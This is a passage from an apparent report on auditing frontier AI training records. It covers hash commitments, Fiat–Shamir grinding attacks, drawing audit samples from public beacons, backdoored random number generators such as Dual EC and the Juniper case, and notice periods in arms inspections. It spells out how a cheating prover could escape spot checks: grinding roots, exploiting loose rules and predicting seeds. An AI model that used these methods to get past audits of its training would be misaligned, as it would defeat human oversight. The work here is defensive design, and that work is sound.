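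The general fix is to hash everything that affects the check. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for checking the answers of commercial language models, includes the full visible answer in the hash, so the provider can't choose the wording after seeing the sample. *VRMaaS* also includes identifiers for the request, the verifier and the configuration, and adds every item in a fixed order with its own label. Without labels or a fixed length for each item, two different records could produce the same string, since joining "12" to "3" gives the same result as joining "1" to "23".

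For a training record, the hash should cover the Merkle root, the training plan, the name of the run, the number of segments, the sample size and the tolerance for re-runs. If the hash left out the sample size, for example, a prover could choose a smaller one after seeing which segments came first.

### The 2025 attack on a standard proof system

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the method can fail even when the hash covers everything. They attacked proof systems based on GKR, a widely used protocol for proving that a large computation is correct. According to Arnon and Yogev, some of these systems help secure blockchains.

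The attack exploits the prover's freedom to choose which computation to prove. The prover picks a program that contains the Fiat–Shamir hash function, so the program can calculate the challenge the proof will have to meet. The prover can then get a false result accepted. The standard security proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no program can contain the random oracle. Switching to a different hash function doesn't remove the problem, since every real hash function is a program.

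One possible defense is to ban programs that can compute the hash. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because hash functions are small and fast while proof systems have to handle large programs. They propose instead that the prover hash its first message to get a puzzle, solve the puzzle, then hash the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the program can do, so the program can't compute the challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly.

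Arnon and Yogev prove their version secure in a model where the program can query the random oracle, which is enough to reproduce attacks of this kind. The proof covers three-message exchanges, and they leave longer ones to future work. They also warn that the proof doesn't rule out attacks that exploit weaknesses in a particular hash function.

The 2025 attack matters for schemes that replace re-running with cryptographic proofs, especially if the prover can choose the program. It doesn't affect ordinary spot checks, because an inspector who re-runs segments doesn't rely on a proof of this kind.

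### Larger samples, slower hashing and a later random value

Checking more segments is a practical remedy for grinding only when each check takes little work. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes checking individual numbers from the calculations within a training step. If an error affects at least 1 percent of the numbers, a sample of 4,605 would miss it with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Even a prover with 2⁶⁰ tries would have about a 1 percent chance of finding a sample that missed the error. The design still doesn't let the prover derive the sample from its own record. The auditor signs the finished record before anyone opens the auditor's seed.

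Slower hashing makes every try take longer. If turning a root into a list takes an hour, an honest prover waits an hour once. A dishonest prover can run its tries in parallel, so 21 machines are enough for 21 tries in the same hour. With a million machines, it could make 720 million tries in a month, and the verifier would need about 2,070 checks to hold the prover's escape probability to 5 percent. The puzzle that Arnon and Yogev propose would also slow grinding, though they designed it for a different attack.

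Adding a later beacon value b to the hash is much more effective. The seed becomes H(R ‖ b), so the prover gains nothing by trying a million roots before b exists. The approach predates its use in AI, and Karamuk and colleagues trace it to proposals that include RFC 3797, a published internet procedure for selecting committee members at random. The organizers publish the list of candidates and announce which random inputs they will use before those inputs exist. *OVIG* uses the same order for its audits of training.

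The rules must allow only one root and one beacon value. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that a party can still grind if it registers many versions before the draw and picks one afterward, or if it can choose which past beacon value to use. With 21 registered roots, the prover in the standing example would escape 63 percent of the time. The paper therefore requires a service that records exactly one version per session before the challenge exists. The paper's software can check the expected beacon value, but others would have to build the registration service.

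This remedy removes part of the method's original appeal, because the prover now needs evidence that it committed to R before b appeared. The two states still don't need a live channel between them, since both can read a public beacon. If the beacon's operator leaks b early, the prover can grind as before. If an agreement fell back on H(R) alone whenever the beacon failed, a cheating prover would have a reason to make the beacon fail.

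## From the drawn number to the opened segments

Adding a later beacon value to the hash stops the prover from steering the challenge by changing its record, but a vaguely worded agreement could still give it a choice. If the rules don't say exactly which beacon value counts, the prover can wait for the draw and argue for whichever reading spares its false segments. Before the prover commits, the two sides therefore need to agree on:

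1. the numbering of the segments, which the Merkle root will fix
2. the beacon, and the exact number of the future round that will supply the random value
3. the number of segments to check, and the rule that turns the random value into that many different segments
4. what happens if the round never appears
5. how long the prover has to open the segments, and what counts as a failure.

The prover then commits, the round appears, both sides compute the list separately, and the prover opens the segments on it.

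### Turning the seed into a list

The seed can be s = H(label ‖ R ‖ b), where R is the prover's Merkle root, b is the beacon value, and the label identifies the run and the purpose of the draw. Hashing the seed with a counter, H(s ‖ 1), H(s ‖ 2) and so on, gives as many random numbers as the draw needs. Each one must then be mapped to a segment number between 1 and 10,000.

The obvious method, dividing by 10,000 and adding one to the remainder, can favor some segments. A 16-bit number lies between 0 and 65,535. That range contains six full blocks of 10,000 and 5,536 leftover numbers, so each of the first 5,536 segments has seven chances of selection, while the others have six. A prover that put its 100 false segments among those with six chances would raise its escape probability at 300 checks from 4.7 to about 6 percent.

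The remedy is to discard any number from 60,000 up before taking the remainder. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, prints a series of hash values in a worked example. The first 16 bits of the first six values give these results:

| Draw | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,181 | Segment 9,182 |
| 2 | 13,969 | Segment 3,970 |
| 3 | 65,153 | Discard |
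| 4 | 6,243 | Segment 6,244 |
| 5 | 62,635 | Discard |
| 6 | 5,098 | Segment 5,099 |

The draw continues until it has produced 300 different segments, skipping any that come up again. Four or five repeats are likely.

Longer numbers make the bias negligible. Eastlake's own method takes remainders of 128-bit numbers, which is harmless for a list of 25 people. Karamuk and colleagues use 64-bit numbers and discard the leftovers anyway. They also offer a method that gives each segment its own random number and selects the segment if that number falls below a threshold. The number of selected segments then varies, typically by about 17 either way around an average of 300, but a segment's position no longer affects its selection.

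### Choices that loose rules leave to the prover

The agreement can prevent the prover from choosing among drand values by naming the round by number. If it instead calls for "the drand value published around noon", one minute of leeway gives the prover 20 lists to choose from and a 62 percent chance of escaping, because the quicknet network publishes 20 values a minute.

"The next round after the commitment arrives" is also ambiguous if several servers record the arrival. In tests by Karamuk and colleagues, commitments reached three servers up to three seconds apart, and the servers chose different rounds in 211 of 420 trials. When the prover named the current round in its signed commitment and every server used the second round after that, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. The servers refused late commitments instead of moving them to another round. The prover had only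 two to five seconds to reach every server, but two states could allow more time by naming a round an hour away.

**Declaring an outage.** A prover that dislikes the list of segments it must open might claim that the beacon value never arrived. Under the agreement, a valid signed copy from anyone can count as proof of publication if it is submitted by a deadline. If a drand round is late, the two sides can wait, because its value will be the same whenever it appears. The NIST beacon may skip a pulse, so the agreement also has to name a substitute whose value is still unpublished when the first source fails. An operator helping the prover could suppress one pulse to get a second list, which would raise the escape probability to 9 percent.

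Eastlake warns against naming too many sources, since each one adds another chance of delay or cancellation. Three or four are enough, and ten are too many.

**Restarting.** The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, uses Eastlake's method to choose a committee from a list of volunteers. In August 2006 the committee's chair canceled a completed draw because the list had come out late and included an ineligible volunteer, though the draw had not picked that person. The chair removed the name and announced a new draw with new random inputs. In IETF's *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006), an email thread about the decision, Phillip Hallam-Baker objected that the process could be trusted only because its administrators could not control it, and that allowing a "redo" destroyed that protection. Brian Carpenter thought a reset was the only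 way to be certain the selection was unbiased.

The late list made the dispute hard to settle. A message in IETF's *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) explained that neither flaw was fatal alone, but together they let people suspect that someone had added the name after seeing the random numbers. A training record whose Merkle root provably predates the draw avoids this problem, so the agreement can ban restarts and keep the original seed.

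A prover might also restart in secret by registering several commitments and abandoning those with unfavorable lists. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues fix a name for the audit in advance and let each server register only one commitment under it. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what they registered, so the prover cannot hide an attempt by withholding the receipt. Because retries are ruled out, a real failure at one server also fails the audit.

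Training runs sometimes crash and resume from an earlier checkpoint, leaving abandoned stretches that may or may not count as segments. If 20 stretches are disputed and the prover can drop any number of them after the draw, it can choose among at least 21 totals. Each total gives a different list of segments to open, so the prover escapes detection at least 63 percent of the time. The parties can prevent this by numbering every stretch, including the abandoned ones, and never changing the numbers.

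Eastlake gives the same advice for committee lists. If the draw picks someone who turns out to be ineligible, the organizers skip that person and continue down the list. IETF's *NOMCOM 2013-14* (2013) lists "151 DRAW AGAIN" among its results, apparently as a placeholder that kept the other numbers unchanged. When a selected volunteer dropped out two years later, the chair announced in IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) that the same seeds would be run again to find the eleventh person. A spot check cannot let the prover withdraw selected segments in this way, because the prover would withdraw exactly those it had falsified. The check should skip only segments that both sides struck out before the draw.

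**Reusing a seed.** One beacon value may have to be used to select segments from several runs, as well as data items for a memorization test. Two draws from the same seed give related results, and if nobody has said which draw belongs to which run, the prover can argue for whichever assignment suits it. A separate label for each use prevents both problems. Yeoh and colleagues add such a label, for example a session number, so that clients who submit the same input in the same period still get different challenges. But a label cannot make an old value secret again, so a value already used to shuffle the training data cannot be used to select the segments to check.

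### How long the prover has to answer

If the commitment covers the whole record, extra time hardly helps a cheating prover. The prover knows which segments it must open but cannot replace them without finding another file with the same hash. The deadline can therefore allow time for practical work such as copying data. Opening 300 segments may require 600 checkpoints, one at each end of each segment. At five terabytes each, that is three petabytes, which would take nearly three days to copy over a 100-gigabit link.

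Cankaya would also let the prover regenerate its records instead of storing them, as long as it can reproduce them exactly. In the example 100-day run, repeating 300 segments would take the original cluster three days, if the starting checkpoints were still available. Cankaya wants to let the verifier challenge old records with newer software, since a cheating prover would have to guess what future tools might find. The agreement would then need to specify how long the prover must keep its records.

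The length of the response period matters much more if the commitment leaves something out. For example, a prover that had not committed to its data could spend that period searching for data to fit its false checkpoints. A short deadline would limit the search, but a prover with more chips could search faster, so it is safer to include the data in the commitment.

### How a check can fail

Cankaya's design distinguishes three failures:

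| What happens | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A record is missing or does not match its hash | The prover fails the challenge |
| The re-run does not reproduce the committed result | An investigation into whether the prover's description was false or the equipment failed |
| The parties' checking computers disagree | No verdict leaves the secure environment, and an investigation begins |

Cankaya leaves the design of the investigation to negotiators but says it must end by determining whether the problem came from error or malice. The two sides would need to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, then agree on how much more the prover must disclose at each stage. If they excused every anomaly as a malfunction, the check would no longer deter violations, while treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

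Disagreements between the computers can also leak secrets. A verifier's computer could send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, so Cankaya proposes a limit on such faults. If the computer could choose which three of 300 checks to answer wrongly, the pattern would carry about 22 bits, which is far too little to steal a model but might reveal a short secret.

The prover's computer could also cause a disagreement in order to block a verdict on a false segment, so an unresolved disagreement can't count as a pass. The two sides could repeat the check on replacement hardware. If that didn't settle the matter, they could treat the segment as failed or continue the investigation.

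### The cost of excusing lost segments

Suppose the agreement forgives up to three unexplained losses among the 300 opened segments. A cheating prover would report any false segments in the draw as lost, and would escape detection whenever the draw contained three or fewer of them, instead of only when it contained none. In the standing example, the draw contains three false segments on average.

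With X for the number of false segments drawn, the escape probability is

P(X ≤ 3) = 4.7% + 14.6% + 22.5% + 22.9% ≈ 65%

The four terms are the chances of drawing zero, one, two and three false segments. The verifier would have to check about 755 segments to bring the total back to 5 percent.

But an agreement that allows no lost segments can penalize honest provers. The last column of this table assumes that an honest prover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally losing each segment, independently of the others.

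| Losses excused | Cheating prover escapes | Honest prover fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 26% |
| 1 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 65% | 0.03% |

Better storage can protect an honest prover without helping a cheating one. If the prover keeps two copies of every segment and each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of loss, it will lose both copies of one segment in a million. Its chance of failing a check that allows no excuses falls to 0.03 percent, the same as with a single copy and three excuses allowed.

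The prover can also report losses before the draw, when it doesn't yet know which segments it will have to open. Even if the agreement let it exclude 20 segments as lost and all 20 were false, it would escape detection only about 9 percent of the time. Losses discovered after the draw should count as failures. Karamuk and colleagues recommend the same treatment for selected items that the data holder doesn't reveal, and note that financial auditing standards take a similar approach.

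These rules cover lost records. A segment that fails its re-run is different, because the prover has produced the committed files and the verifier can repeat the calculation on other machines. A failure caused by a real equipment fault should disappear on some of them.

### Opening a few values instead of whole segments

A verifier could reduce its work by checking a few values from a calculation instead of repeating all of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this for the answers of a trained model. The model passes numbers through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron's value depends on values from the layer before:

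aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aᵢ are the incoming values, wᵢⱼ are the weights, and φ is a fixed function. The prover commits to the weights and to every neuron's value. A random draw then picks a neuron in the last layer, one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. For each neuron on this path, the prover opens the incoming values and weights, and the verifier repeats the small calculation above. Checking isolated neurons would work less well because a substituted model often differs noticeably only in the later layers.

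For Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, checking a path took 12.44 milliseconds, and the prover had to send about 3.4 megabytes. A full cryptographic proof of the same kind of calculation, made with zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check, but was only 183 kilobytes.

Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge values for Llama-2-7B that would pass the test. All of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked through the forgeries showed a clear mismatch. But if a forger altered only one value in a layer of 4,096 neurons, checking one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. A 95 percent chance would require at least 12,300 paths, or about 42 gigabytes of openings. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary tampering with language models as an open problem.

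Re-running a whole segment is slower but recalculates every value in it, so a false value can pass only if its effect stays within the tolerance. The re-run can also be done inside a sealed cluster, whereas the path method shows the verifier some of the model's weights and internal values.

The path method can't yet replace re-running training. Anchuri and colleagues designed it only for models already trained correctly, and it doesn't check how the training data changed the weights. In reinforcement learning, it might help check the answers the model generated for its own training, but the verifier would still have to re-run the weight updates.

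## Backdoored and faulty random number generators

The verifier also depends on its random number generator, because careful rules for turning a seed into a list don't help if the prover can predict the seed. The generator may have a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets anyone with the right secret predict its output. In a private draw, a prover with that secret would know the whole list. A joint draw protects a state only as long as its rival can't predict that state's contribution, so a state with a compromised generator loses this protection without noticing.

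### What statistical tests can find

Statistical tests check for patterns that random numbers should not have. For example, counting the ones in a million bits is enough to expose a faulty generator that produces ones 50.5 percent of the time. Fair bits would contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. The faulty generator would give about 505,000, which is ten standard deviations too many.

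A manufacturer could build a device with a secret 256-bit key K inside that publishes H(K ‖ 1), H(K ‖ 2), H(K ‖ 3) and so on. The output would contain about as many ones as zeros and have no visible patterns. However much of it a tester collected, they would have to guess K or find a weakness in the hash function to tell it from true randomness. The manufacturer, who knows K, could calculate every number years in advance.

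### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

The best-known generator with a suspected backdoor is Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which NIST included in a 2006 standard. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of number pairs that satisfy a particular equation. NIST said in a 2013 presentation that the points ultimately came from the generator's designers at the National Security Agency (NSA).

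A rule for adding points makes it possible to multiply a point by a whole number, by adding it to itself that many times. On a large curve, nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the multiplier. Write x(A) for the first coordinate of a point A. If the generator's internal state is the number s, each step produces

- the output, x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- the next state, x(sP)

An outsider can't work out s from the output. But there is always some number d for which P = dQ, and anyone who knows it can calculate

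d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, which determines all later output.

A small example of the attack uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17. With Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, then 2Q = (6, 3) and the output is 6 (this version drops no bits). The next state is 16, the first coordinate of 2P = (16, 13).

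Someone who sees only the 6 can find the two points on the curve that start with 6, (6, 3) and (6, 14). Multiplying them by 3 gives (16, 13) and (16, 4). Both start with 16, so the next state is 16, and the next output is the first coordinate of 16Q, which is 10.

On the standard's 256-bit curve, the attacker also has to guess the 16 missing bits. About half of the 65,536 possibilities don't match any point, which leaves roughly 32,000. The attacker calculates the next state for each and keeps the one that correctly predicts the next few bits of output.

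### The 2007 warning and the 2013 disclosures

Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they pointed out that the standard did not explain where Q came from. They tested the attack by substituting a Q for which they knew the secret, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state every time. A verifier's seed could easily be that long. If the verifier took its seeds directly from Dual EC and revealed one after Monday's check, anyone who knew d could calculate Tuesday's seed.

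Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and didn't know whether the designer knew the secret. They suggested dropping about half the bits of each output and generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator. Certified products could do neither, because they had to use the standard's P and Q and output a fixed number of bits per step.

According to *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the generator, a revision in March 2007 had already made one kind of attack easier. Users could mix extra input into the state at the start of each request. In the original version, this stopped an attacker who had recovered sP, even if they guessed the extra input correctly. The revision added another update of the state at the end of each request, which the attacker could calculate before trying different guesses for the extra input.

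In September 2013, newspapers published leaked documents about an NSA program that spent $250 million a year on work that included weakening commercial security products. The documents referred to the standard that contained Dual EC. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). The final revision kept the other three generators.

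The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept a backdoor. The leaked documents strongly suggest that the NSA intended one. But nobody has published the secret number for the standard's points, so outsiders cannot confirm that the agency has it.

### How long the attack takes

Real software doesn't always reveal enough output for the simple attack. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how long it would take to break encrypted web connections. They replaced the standard's points with their own so they would know the secret, and ran the attacks on a cluster of 16 server processors.

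| Software | Consecutive bytes visible in a connection | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | 31 to 60 | 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 28 | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, first attack | 28 | 63 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, second attack | 30 on average | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | 32 | 1 second |

Each hidden byte multiplies the number of possible states by 256. With 28 bytes visible instead of 30, the attacker has about two billion candidates to try instead of 32,000.

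OpenSSL needed a repair because a bug stopped the certified version from running with Dual EC at all. The one-second attack assumes the attacker knows two numbers the software mixes in, a process number and a counter. If the attacker has to guess both, the attack takes at least 83 minutes, and every extra unknown bit of the counter doubles that time. With 20 extra bits, it would take up to 166 years on the same machines. Mixing in unpredictable input therefore slows the attack, even when the generator has a backdoor.

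A 2008 proposal could also have made the attack easier by letting connections reveal much longer random strings. According to its text, the US Department of Defense had requested it. The proposal never became a standard, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in BSAFE for C, switched off.

A beacon can hide its generator's raw output by hashing it before publication, as NIST's does. Hashing would stop an outsider from recovering Dual EC's state from the published numbers, but a manufacturer that already knows what the generator will produce could still predict them.

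### Juniper's changed constant

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that runs its NetScreen firewalls. The code could let an attacker decrypt customers' private connections. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed what had happened by comparing dozens of versions of the software (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018).

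Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, with its own Q instead of the standard one. The software was supposed to use Dual EC's output only to start up another generator, which would have hidden the bytes an attacker needs. But the two parts of the program shared a loop counter, and Dual EC left it at its final value, so the other generator never ran. The firewall also sends a random number openly at the start of each connection. In the same release, Juniper lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the minimum of 26 an attacker needs.

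In 2012 someone changed Q in Juniper's source code. Whoever chose the new Q presumably knew the matching secret and could decrypt the traffic. Anyone who had the secret for Juniper's original Q lost that ability. Official releases contained the new Q for about three years.

Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the attack by installing their own Q on a Juniper device and decrypting connections from recorded traffic. Without the secret, no statistical test could have distinguished the changed software's output from that of earlier versions. A certification laboratory had also missed the fact that one generator never ran.

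The change to the constant is well documented, but who made it is less certain. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) attributed it to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. A former US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had required Dual EC for some contracts. The Pentagon declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper, and China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

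Juniper has not explained how it generated its original Q, so it is unclear whether anyone could exploit the software before 2012. If the Bloomberg account is right, Chinese hackers exploited an algorithm that the NSA had designed. A state that put a backdoor in its own inspectors' generators would run the same risk, because a rival would need to replace only one number to learn which segments the inspectors were going to check.

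### Why Intel's generator drew suspicion

The 2013 disclosures also raised doubts about RDRAND, an instruction that returns random numbers from a generator inside Intel's processors. One circuit on the chip produces unpredictable bits, and others scramble them with AES, a standard cipher, before any program can read them. Intel left out the usual test connections because an attacker might exploit them. Their absence also keeps the chip's owner from examining the unscrambled bits, and AES output looks random even if its input hardly varies.

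In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Metzger (2013) called on chip companies to give access to the raw output, arguing that users should not have to trust everyone in a long supply chain. A commenter on a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the lack of test access would have seemed a sensible compromise three months earlier.

The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, decided to stop passing numbers from Intel's generator and a similar one by VIA directly to programs, and instead to feed them into Yarrow, a software generator that combines several sources. The FreeBSD Project's *EuroBSDcon 2013 Developer Summit Special Status Report* (2013) says of the Intel and VIA generators that "we cannot trust them any more".

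Linux already mixed RDRAND with other sources. In reply to a petition, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, argued that this improved the random numbers even if the NSA had a backdoor in the chip (Torvalds, 2013). That is true if the chip's numbers are independent of the other inputs. However, Nemo (2013), in *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say*, cautioned that mixing guarantees nothing if Intel is the adversary. The processor that generates the random number also runs the mixing program, so in principle it could read the other inputs and return a number that cancels them out, as the last contributor to an open joint draw can.

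### A hardware trojan that passes the tests

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design without adding any parts. They changed the dopants, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts, in selected memory cells. Each altered cell then held a fixed 0 or 1, whatever the chip tried to store. They needed to change only four of a cell's 32 transistors.

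The generator makes each random number by encrypting a 128-bit value with AES under a 128-bit key. The trojan fixes the whole key and all but n bits of the value. Someone who knows the fixed bits has only 2ⁿ possible outputs to consider instead of 2¹²⁸. The output still looks random to everyone else because of the encryption, and with n = 32 it passed NIST's full set of statistical tests.

The trojan also has to pass a self-test that the generator runs whenever the chip starts up. The test feeds known data through the circuits and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. The attacker can simulate the test and try different fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes about two billion tries on average. The test still detects ordinary manufacturing faults.

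A more specialized test could detect this version, because a generator with only 2³² possible outputs should repeat a 128-bit number after about 80,000 outputs, while a sound one practically never would. But with n = 64, a repeat would take around five billion outputs, and an attacker with the computing power of Bitcoin's miners could still try all 2⁶⁴ possibilities in a fraction of a second.

This helps a prover more if the verifier publishes a hash of its seed in advance, because the prover can then find the seed by trying every output, as with any seed that is too short. Without the hash, the prover would have 2³² possible lists and could not tell which was real.

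Becker and colleagues thought it impractical to find such changes by inspecting a large chip under a microscope. Inspection also destroys the chip, and anyone comparing it with a reference chip must first prove that the reference chip is genuine. But they worked with a design derived from Intel's, not with Intel's chips, and knew of no hardware trojan found in practice. Their work shows that tests can miss a trojan, but it isn't evidence that RDRAND contains one.

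### Accidental faults at AMD and Debian

A generator can also fail without sabotage. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7055, October 2025* (2025) warned of a fault in RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers on AMD processors. On processors with AMD's Zen 5 design, it could return zero too often while reporting success. Software that relied on the success signal would accept those zeros as random.

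AMD confirmed the fault and planned updates for the affected processors. It said that in the meantime software could treat a zero as a failure and try again. Discarding zeros does little harm because a working generator produces a 32-bit zero only once in about 4.3 billion tries. A simple statistical test works well for this fault because nobody designed it to evade one.

From 2006 to 2008, a bug in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, made some encryption keys guessable. While trying to get rid of a software warning, a developer had removed code that fed unpredictable data into OpenSSL's random number generator. Almost the only input that still varied was the process number, which the system assigns to each running program and which had at most 32,768 values. For a given key type, key length and kind of processor, the affected computers could therefore make at most 32,768 different keys,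 few enough for anyone to generate and try them all.

The same bug in a verifier's computer would limit it to 32,768 seeds. A published hash would again reveal the seed. Without a hash, the prover could still calculate every possible list and falsify the 100 segments that appeared on the fewest lists. In the running example with 300 checks, this would raise its escape probability only from 4.7 to about 6 percent.

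### Eddie Tipton's rigged lottery draws

The closest precedent for sabotage of a scheduled public draw comes from American lotteries. Eddie Tipton was head of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, which supplied several states with the computers that drew their winning numbers. He wrote the random number software and added code that took effect only on a few dates each year, and only if the draw fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time in the evening.

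On those dates, the software started from values that Tipton could largely predict, which narrowed the winning numbers from millions of combinations to a few hundred. Tipton and several associates bought tickets with those combinations. The scheme produced winning tickets in five states between 2005 and 2011, including one for a $16.5 million jackpot in Iowa that was never paid. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years in prison.

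One insider could predict most of the result, even though everyone knew the rules and the time of each draw and nobody could change a ticket afterward. Testing the machine on an ordinary day would not have exposed the problem, because the extra code did not run on those days.

Knowing that the challenge is one of a few hundred possibilities would help a dishonest prover a lot. Suppose it wants to falsify 100 of 10,000 segments and knows that the challenge will be one of 200 lists, each with 300 segments. It can pick 150 of those lists and falsify only segments that appear on none of them. About 10,000 × 0.97¹⁵⁰, or 104, segments qualify, which is enough. It then escapes detection at least 75 percent of the time, compared with 4.7 percent if it knew nothing about the challenge.

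### Building a draw that both states can trust

Rival states probably can't agree on a chip that both would trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design therefore limits shared equipment to parts that both sides can inspect, such as optical splitters. If inspecting a part would destroy it, either side could demand that it be replaced with a spare and taken apart in a laboratory.

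In a joint draw, each state should make its own number from several independent sources. If a rival has a 5 percent chance of compromising any one source, it has about a 0.01 percent chance of compromising all three sources in a set of three, provided they are independent. Three devices with the same processor would not be. Each state should also combine the two states' numbers on its own computer and compare its result with the other's, so that no single chip or program can decide the outcome.

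**Constants with a public derivation.** The derivation of a fixed number should be public. The designers of SHA-256 took its starting constants from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. Anyone with a calculator can check the first constant by multiplying the fractional part of √2 by 2³² and rounding down, which gives 1,779,033,703.

Dual EC's designers could have chosen Q with a public hash, leaving nobody with a known shortcut. The choice of formula must also be hard to dispute, because a designer who tries a million reasonable-looking formulas can still pick the one whose result is most useful to them. Both states should also check that the software they run contains the agreed constants, because checking Juniper's original release would not have revealed the later change.

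Ten-sided dice, which Colorado uses for its election audits, are easy to inspect and contain no software. A 256-bit seed takes 78 rolls. Even if one face came up 20 percent of the time instead of 10, nobody could guess the sequence, because the most likely one would have a probability of only about 1 in 2¹⁸¹. Hashing the rolls removes any visible bias. The people in the room would still have to watch for someone swapping the dice or misreporting a roll.

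Each state should record the numbers from every source before mixing them, and publish them after the draw so that anyone can repeat the calculation. This would have exposed code like Tipton's, because untampered software given the same inputs would have produced different winning numbers. It would not show that the inputs were random. For that, each state has to rely on at least one source that it is confident its rival could neither predict nor alter.

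## Notice periods and foreknowledge in arms inspections

Arms inspectors have much the same problem as a verifier of training records, but they can't use a cryptographic hash to detect changes to a missile base. A state that learns early which base they will visit can clear it before they arrive, even if the inspectors chose it at random. Most arms treaties still require notice, from two hours to a day or more. The treaties limit the harm by controlling what inspectors announce first and what the inspected state must then leave in place.

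### Why states insist on notice

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and to inspect each other's bases. Under the inspection protocol, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative has put online, the inspected state must prepare for a visit by approving the flight plan, sending escorts to meet the plane, examining the team's equipment, and providing food, lodging and transport. At the base, it has up to an hour for briefings and safety procedures.

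Notice also gives a base time to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. INF escorts check that the inspectors' equipment has no other use, and they take any photographs themselves and give each side a copy. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limits weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft, lets the inspected state cover sensitive objects. *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992), the version in British law, includes this right.

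States also limit inspections to protect their sovereignty. INF escorts accompany inspectors throughout their stay and largely control where they travel. Each state has a reason to accept such limits on its own inspectors, because the same limits apply to its rival's. The UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s required no notice, but the winners of a war imposed them, as Tucker (1996), a former inspector there, points out in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. Tucker considers them far more intrusive than any negotiated system could be.

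### What each treaty gives away, and when

The table shows how much warning the inspected state gets. START is the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and New START is its 2010 successor. The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access in states that accept it.

| Agreement | Notice before the team arrives | When the state learns the site | Time until inspectors get there |
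|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 16 hours | 4 to 24 hours after arrival (up to 48 in the first round) | 9 hours after naming |
| START | 16 hours (32 under New START) | 4 to 24 or 4 to 48 hours after arrival, depending on the type of inspection | 9 hours after naming, or 24 for some visits to bases with road-mobile missiles |
| CFE, declared sites | 36 hours | 1 to 16 hours after arrival | 9 hours after naming |
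| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | 12 hours | With the notice | Up to 108 hours after arrival for entry to the site |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting | With the notice | When the notice runs out |

If an INF team gives notice at 8 a.m. on Monday and lands at midnight, it can name the target base at 4 a.m. on Tuesday. The base must stop moving missiles, launchers and support equipment by 5 a.m., and the inspectors must be there by 1 p.m. The Soviet or American government therefore has 20 hours' warning of an inspection somewhere, but the base has only one hour in which it can legally move a missile after learning that it is the target.

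An hour is enough to drive a missile out of the gate if it is already on its launcher. The hour starts at the time the team set in advance for naming the base, so a team that names it early gives the base longer to act. Once the hour is up, the base has to enforce the freeze itself for eight hours, because the inspectors haven't arrived. A satellite might detect a launcher leaving, but not someone carrying out a box of documents, which the freeze doesn't cover anyway.

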